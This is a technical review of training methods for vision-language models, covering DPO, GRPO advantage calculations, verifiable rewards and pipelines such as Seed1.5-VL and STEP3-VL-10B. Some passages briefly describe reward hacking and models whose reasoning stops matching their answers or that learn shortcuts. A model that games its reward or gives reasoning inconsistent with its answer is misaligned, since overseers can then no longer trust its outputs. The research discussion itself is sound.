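DPO improved captions slightly but lowered yes/no accuracy by 12 points. mDPO avoided most of that loss, which suggests its extra terms still help on a newer model. OPA-DPO produced worse captions than the untrained model, so its earlier success did not carry over to this setting.

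GRPO used fresh answers and still had lower caption scores than DPO, because it trained the model to mention fewer objects. SCAPO, Long and colleagues' own method, also used fresh answers but rewarded each clause separately, and it had the best caption scores. Fresh answers are evidently not enough if the reward makes it safer to leave things out. SCAPO also led on the yes/no questions, but its model wrote a description of the image first and used it to answer. That procedure alone raised the untrained model's accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9%, and training added only another half a point.

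### DPO and MPO in recent models

DPO remains in use, usually after SFT and sometimes alongside reinforcement learning. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2.5-VL used DPO, while Meta combined DPO with reinforcement learning for Llama 4. Both models date from 2025. Seed1.5-VL and STEP3-VL-10B were trained with PPO instead, and LoopVL with GRPO. The InternVL team kept MPO as an offline stage after SFT and later added online reinforcement learning after MPO.

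## Group-relative training and rewards that can be checked automatically

DPO removes the reward model, the critic and the need to sample new answers during training. A team that wants the policy to keep learning from its own latest answers can still drop the critic, the reward model or both. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, and verifiable rewards replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer. LoopVL uses both. This combination is common, which is probably why people often treat the two as one method.

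Group-relative training and automatically checked rewards can each be used without the other. StepFun trained STEP3-VL-10B on checked answers but kept PPO and its critic. GRPO needs only a score for each answer, which can come from a reward model or a program. In *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off in dropping the critic. PPO's updates tend to be less noisy but require more memory and computation, while GRPO is more sensitive to noisy rewards and to which answers end up in a group.

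### How GRPO computes advantages

For each image and question, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers. If answer $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in the answer gets this advantage, which then goes into the same kind of clipped objective as in PPO.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HopChain*, include a counting question that makes a good example: how many dots do the five ladybirds in a picture have together? The right answer is 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 19. Suppose that the policy answers eight times and says 19 twice. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

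$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Successes and failures count for more when they are rare. The group average replaces the critic's prediction of how well the policy usually does on a question. Because the average comes from answers about the same image, it reflects how hard that image is, without a second network having to learn this.

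In exchange, the policy has to generate several answers to each question, and GRPO doesn't score the parts of an answer separately. An answer that counts 2, 4, 2, 5 and 6 dots also reaches 19, because its two mistakes cancel out. It gets the same advantage as any other right answer, +1.73, so training makes both miscounts more likely.

### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, can change the policy. If the policy is right with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, all eight rewards match with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ and 10% at $p = 0.25$, but 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 85% at $p = 0.02$. Very easy and very hard questions therefore waste most of the computation spent on them.

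Wang, Liu and colleagues had a weaker model try each question eight times and removed the questions it always got right. They then sampled eight answers per question from each of the two models they wanted to train, and more than half of the questions had both right and wrong answers.

PPO does not have quite the same problem, because if the critic expects 0.9 and all eight answers earn 1, each still gets a small positive advantage. Teams that use PPO still filter questions by difficulty. StepFun, for example, tried each question 24 times and kept those with at least one success and one failure.

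### Programs that check answers about images

A verifiable reward needs questions whose answers a program can check. ByteDance's team collected over a million science and maths problems with images for Seed1.5-VL, according to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*. They told the model to put its final answer in a marked box, and a program converted the contents to a mathematical expression and compared it with the known answer. They left out prompts with several questions or with complex phrases as answers, because the program might have graded them wrongly.

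The team also removed the options from multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses is right twice in eight attempts on average, and in that case GRPO would give each lucky guess an advantage of +1.73. They also removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, or from the text and a caption. Rewarding answers to these questions doesn't teach the policy to use the image, and may teach it to ignore the image.

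StepFun's verifier for general visual tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, is more flexible than a matching program. It accepts the same answer in different notation and penalises a right answer that follows from flawed reasoning. Before training, StepFun ran it four times on each prompt and kept only the prompts on which all four runs agreed. Because GPT-OSS-120B takes only text as input, it can reject incorrect arithmetic but can't check a claim against the image, such as the number of dots on a ladybird.

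For questions about where something is, the model outputs the corners of a box, and the usual reward is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B_{\text{predicted}} \cap B_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{predicted}} \cup B_{\text{true}}|}$$

If the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At 50 pixels, it falls to 0.33. Right-or-wrong marking can give every answer in a group the same reward, but this graded score rarely does. However, the IoU is zero once the shift reaches 100 pixels, so a near miss gets no more reward than a box in the wrong corner of the image. StepFun used either IoU or the distance from the correct position, depending on the task,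 with a reward that falls steeply as the error grows. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used IoU as the reward for object detection.

Puzzles are convenient because the program that generates them also produces the solution. ByteDance's team generated more than 20,000 puzzles and checked them against public puzzle benchmarks to avoid training on test questions. They also trained the model to find the differences between two images, describe them and mark them with boxes. To make a pair, they masked part of a photograph and had an image generator fill the gap, then dropped pairs that looked too similar. For finer differences, such as the width of a line, they edited the code of vector drawings.

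### Questions that need several looks at the image

Wang, Liu and colleagues designed their questions so that a correct final number depends on a chain of observations. In one question, about an infographic on censorship, the model has to count the letters at the end of a web address, find the chart segment with that percentage, check whether a book cover has the same colour as the segment, and continue to the final answer, 26. One model located objects, and a large VLM wrote questions about them. Four annotators solved each question independently, and the team kept it only if all four got the same number.

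They added 6,000 to 8,000 of these questions to a similar amount of maths data and trained two Qwen3.5 models. Their algorithm, SAPO, uses GRPO's advantage formula but replaces the hard clipping limit with a weight that fades gradually. Compared with training on the maths data alone, the extra questions raised each model's scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks. The team also tested shortened questions on the smaller, 35-billion-parameter model. The table shows that model's average score on five benchmarks.

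| Training of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 63.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the original maths data | 68.5 |
| With the last step of each new question | 64.3 |
| With the second half of each new question | 66.7 |
| With the full questions | 70.4 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the full chain matters, and the scores support this. But training on the shortened questions gave worse results than adding no new questions, a result they don't discuss. New images with checkable answers are therefore not enough to improve a model. A last step cut off from its chain may be too easy to teach the model much, or may make little sense by itself.

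### Seed1.5-VL's mixed run

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, such as a request for advice about a room in a photograph. ByteDance's team trained Seed1.5-VL on both kinds of prompt in the same run. They shuffled the prompts together, so each batch contained both, and treated them differently:

| | Open-ended prompts | Checkable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The preference dataset | Science and maths problems, object location, puzzles, games |
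| Reward | The reward model's preference for the answer over a reference answer | A verifier's result |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | 4 or 8 |
| KL coefficient | 0.00001 | 0 |

The algorithm was a variant of PPO. The team used one critic for both kinds of prompt, which was possible because both rewards ranged from 0 to 1. They initialized the critic with the reward model's weights and trained it for 100 steps on the SFT model's answers before the main run.

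Keeping the critic let the team generate only one answer to each open-ended prompt and use the extra attempts on the checkable prompts, which they considered harder and more in need of exploration. GRPO can't learn from a group of one, because a single answer's reward always equals the group average.

The team used a small KL penalty on open-ended prompts to limit reward hacking, and dropped it on checkable prompts to let the model explore. If the log-ratios between the policy and the reference model add up to 100 over an answer, the penalty is only 0.001, compared with a maximum reward of 1. Other parts of the design, such as comparing each answer with a good reference, probably did more to prevent reward hacking.

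The model had to write its reasoning and then its solution in a fixed format, and a response in the wrong format received no reward. The reward model was given only the solution. ByteDance's team left the reasoning unsupervised so that the model could find its own ways of reasoning. During the first round of this training, the model started to write phrases like "let me look at the image again", although no examples in the SFT data were labelled to teach this.

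To select the open-ended prompts, the team also balanced the types of task, scored several answers to each prompt, and dropped prompts whose best answer scored barely above the average. If the reward and the KL divergence both rose quickly on a prompt early in training, they treated it as easy and used it less.

In each round, the policy wrote 4,096 answers, and the team made eight updates with a clipping range of 0.2. The run took 60,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 1.3 million used for pretraining, and the reward model took another 24,000. All the answers in this stage included long reasoning, but the model's short answers also improved considerably. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* doesn't compare the mixed run with separate stages, or PPO with GRPO, so we can't tell which of these choices mattered.

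### STEP3-VL-10B: checkable tasks first

According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* of January 2026, StepFun trained on automatically checkable tasks and open-ended prompts in separate stages. The first 600 iterations used checkable tasks, with 512 prompts per iteration and 16 answers to each prompt, or about 4.9 million answers in total. The next 300 used open-ended prompts, with eight answers to each. Another 500 used checkable tasks again, this time to train the model to combine several of its own earlier attempts.

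StepFun sampled 8 or 16 answers to every prompt, so it could have used the group's average reward as the baseline instead of training a critic. The only reason the report gives for using a critic is that the team followed two earlier projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Open-Vision-Reasoner. Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ were 1, so the advantage at each token was the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that token.

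For open-ended prompts, a reward model compared each answer with one from a stronger model, reasoning about both before giving a score. StepFun added penalties for behaviour the reward model might miss. Answers with invented references or links earned zero, and answers that mixed languages or sounded overconfident lost reward.

During the first 600 iterations, the reward climbed to nearly 0.8 and had not levelled off. The average length of the answers rose and then returned to where it started. StepFun found that this happened because answers to reasoning problems grew longer while answers to perception tasks, such as reading text or locating objects, grew shorter. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the model settle on the right reading of the image, which it could previously reach only in some of its attempts. If so, this training makes the model's existing perception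 more reliable rather than giving it new perceptual abilities.

StepFun also suspects that longer reasoning doesn't help perception because people rarely write down how they look at things, so the training text contains few examples of it. The final 500 iterations worked around this by having the model work out an answer from 16 of its own attempts. This raised its score on CountQA, a counting benchmark, from 33.7 to 38.3 and its score on MathVision from 70.8 to 76.0, but the model has to write the 16 attempts first.

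### How recent pipelines combine the parts

| Model | SFT | Preference stage | Checkable rewards | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL (2025) | About 50,000 image examples, plus text and long reasoning | In the same run as the checkable prompts | Programs for maths, boxes, puzzles and games | PPO variant |
| STEP3-VL-10B (2026) | 226 billion tokens | 300 iterations, after the first checkable stage | Text model as verifier, plus overlap and distance | PPO |
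| LoopVL (2026) | 16.8 billion tokens | None | Rules | GRPO |
| Qwen3.5 models in *HopChain* (2026) | Internal data | None in these experiments | Match with the known answer | SAPO |

The last row describes a research experiment. Wang, Liu and colleagues used earlier versions of the training data, so the row does not show the recipe for the released Qwen3.5 models.

The InternVL3.5 paper calls its training order, MPO followed by online reinforcement learning, a cascade. Many of MPO's preference pairs consist of a correct and an incorrect solution, so checked answers can be used at the preference stage as well.

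In the table, the two pipelines that train on preferences use PPO, and the other two use group averages. Four pipelines are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that PPO was still in use for new VLMs in 2026, and that readers can infer little about the algorithm from the phrase "trained with verifiable rewards".

### Right answers with the wrong reasons

When a program checks only the final answer, the reward does not depend on the reasoning before it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the reasoning. They gave fairly simple questions about objects and their positions to five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning.

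| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Range of the five trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 55.3 | 53.3–57.6 |
| CV-Bench | 78.6 | 72.7–82.3 |
| Spatial-MM, objects | 70.0 | 68.7–72.2 |
| Spatial-MM, several steps | 61.2 | 50.2–58.3 |
| WhatsUp | 96.9 | 94.4–97.4 |

None of the five trained models beat the original on every benchmark, and all five did worse than it on the multi-step Spatial-MM questions. Two of them recovered most or all of that loss when the researchers made them skip the reasoning. The models had different training data, so these results can't be generalised to all reinforcement learning, but gains on maths benchmarks evidently don't guarantee gains on simple visual questions.

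Zhao and colleagues then added a misleading caption to the question, or began the model's reasoning with a false statement. Both lowered accuracy substantially. Some models still answered many questions correctly after the false statement, but their reasoning often ended with a different option from the one they chose. The models that handled misleading text best were also the most inconsistent, even on unmodified questions. Commercial models made the same kinds of mistakes, but less often, and sometimes pointed out that the added text was wrong.

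In their own training runs, Zhao and colleagues found that as accuracy rose, the model's reasoning matched its answers less well. Training on examples with misleading captions made the model harder to mislead but did not stop this decline. A reward for consistency restored the match, but combining it with the misleading captions made training unstable, and the model sometimes relied on shortcuts again.

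They use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning and the answer agree, which is narrower than faithfulness to the image. A text-only model judged this agreement. If the reasoning describes a rider on the parked motorcycle and the answer says that the rider is a woman, the two are consistent even if the image shows no rider.

### Better reasoning or better perception

The benchmark scores in *HopChain* suggest that reinforcement learning improves some abilities far more than others. When trained on all of the data, the 35-billion-parameter model rose from 62.0 to 76.1 on MathVision, but its score on HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, stayed at 66.5. The larger model gained 6.3 points on MathVision and 2.1 on HallusionBench. Annotators examined the larger model's wrong answers after it had been trained on maths data and found that mistakes in perception were the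 most common.

Wang, Liu and colleagues cite a study by Li, Li and Zhou that examines models layer by layer to look for the cause. Its vision score counts questions that a model answers correctly with the real image but incorrectly with a black one. A second score counts maths questions that a model answers correctly both with the image and with a written description replacing it. A third score uses problems without images. The table compares the SFT and reinforcement-learning checkpoints of three public model families.

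| Model family | Vision | Image or description | Text-only reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

The vision score fell in two families and rose in one, while the second score rose in all three. The scores are whole numbers, so each test may have had as few as 100 questions, and a five-point change could easily be due to chance. The agreement between the families is more convincing than any single figure.

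To find where the change happens, the researchers built hybrid models with the first third of the layers from the SFT checkpoint and the rest from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint. In every family, the hybrid beat the SFT checkpoint by one to five points on the second and third scores. The vision score dropped by five points in one family and seven in another.

Their freezing experiment gives weaker support than they suggest for the conclusion that training gains depend on updating the middle and late layers. With the late layers frozen, the text-only reasoning score still rose from 26 to 34, the same as in full training, and with the middle layers frozen it reached 38. Full training also lowered the MathVision score from 18.4 to 14.1, so that benchmark cannot show that freezing layers removes a gain.

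Long reasoning also helps Seed1.5-VL on some tasks and hurts it on others. It raised the model's MathVision score from 65.5 to 68.7, but lowered its score for reading text in images (TextVQA) from 84.2 to 81.8 and made its distance estimates less accurate.

Reinforcement learning can still improve answers to purely visual questions. Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained VLMs to play games and also asked them to count the holes in a FrozenLake grid or name the value of a card. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 percentage points, although the reward depended only on game play. SFT on 2,400 expert games per environment did not produce a similar gain. Probes found little change in the vision encoder, so these rewards seem to improve perception mainly by helping the language model make better use of what the encoder already captures.

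### Rewarding the link to the image

If checking the final answer is not enough, a team can also reward the description of the image. Min and colleagues lower the advantage of phrases that a trained checker marks as false. Zhang, Liu and colleagues have a cheaper method that needs no labels. They find the things that an answer mentions, detect objects in the image, and use CLIP to measure how well each mention $m_j$ matches its best region $r_i$:

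$$s_{\text{visual}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i \, \cos\big(f(r_i), f(m_j)\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of mentions and $f$ gives CLIP's vector for a region or a phrase. Four other scores measure whether the reasoning supports the answer, shares its wording, avoids repetition and follows from step to step. The reward is a weighted sum of all five.

This training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six benchmarks from 74.8 to 81.4, with the largest gain on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge and reasoning. On V*, where the model has to find small details, it gained only 2.1 points. Some of the improvement may not come from training, because the method also generates several answers at test time and picks the one with the highest reward.

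The visual score checks whether the things an answer mentions are in the picture, but not what the answer says about them. "The truck is left of the car" and "the car is left of the truck" get the same score because they mention the same two objects. Mentioning a rider who isn't in the picture would probably lower the score, but giving a wrong position or count would not. The paper calls its method GRPO, but it isn't quite that, because the published loss multiplies each answer's log-probability by that answer's reward without subtracting a group average.

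### Forgetting earlier tasks

Several earlier studies found that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than SFT does. A likely reason is that the model learns from its own answers, which keeps each update close to its current behaviour. Three studies from 2026 tested this on VLMs that learn one task after another, and all three found that the models still forget.

Lou and colleagues split 200 kinds of object into ten tasks and trained Qwen2-VL-2B on them in turn, with five labelled images of each kind and no access to images from earlier tasks. The model forgot less of the earlier tasks with GRPO than with SFT, but it still forgot a considerable amount. They then looked at groups in which every answer had received the maximum reward. Ordinary GRPO treats these answers alike, even though some were far more likely under the new policy than under the policy from the previous task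 and others were about equally likely under both.

Their method, RaPO, adds a reward for staying close to the previous policy. For an answer $y$ with $m$ tokens,

$$D(y) = \max\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})},\; 0\right), \qquad R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, e^{-\alpha D(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from the end of the previous task, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the size and steepness of the bonus. The bonus changes how answers rank within a group, so that of two right answers, the one closer to the old policy gets the higher advantage. A KL penalty in the loss, by contrast, applies to all answers regardless of their reward.

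It also means that when every answer in a group is right, the advantages are no longer all zero, which creates a new problem. Suppose two right answers have $D$ of 0.1 and 1, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Their rewards are 1.09 and 1.04. Dividing by the standard deviation of this pair turns the small gap into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those of right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. RaPO instead divides by a running average of the standard deviation over earlier batches. If that average is 0.4, the advantages are only about +0.07 and −0.07.

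Lou and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the rewards in groups where every answer was right. Rewarding only the answers close to the old policy reduced forgetting, and rewarding only the distant ones made it worse. This shows that the bonus helps reduce forgetting, but not that all-correct groups cause it in ordinary GRPO, where they have no effect because all their advantages are zero.

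*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same problem on a sequence of recent visual reasoning datasets and attributes it to changes in the model's behaviour on the earlier tasks. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) compares its own method, confusingly named RAPO, with RLOO, which scores each answer against the average of the others in its group. RAPO reduced forgetting by 79.8%. In the examples shown, the RLOO model could no longer read certain text or recognise certain medical targets, and its reasoning stopped matching its answers.

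All these experiments exclude the earlier data, which a team training its own model usually still has. ByteDance avoided training in sequence within a run by mixing every kind of prompt into each batch. StepFun trained in sequence, and its preference stage contained no checkable prompts. A team that copies this order should therefore repeat the maths and perception tests after that stage.
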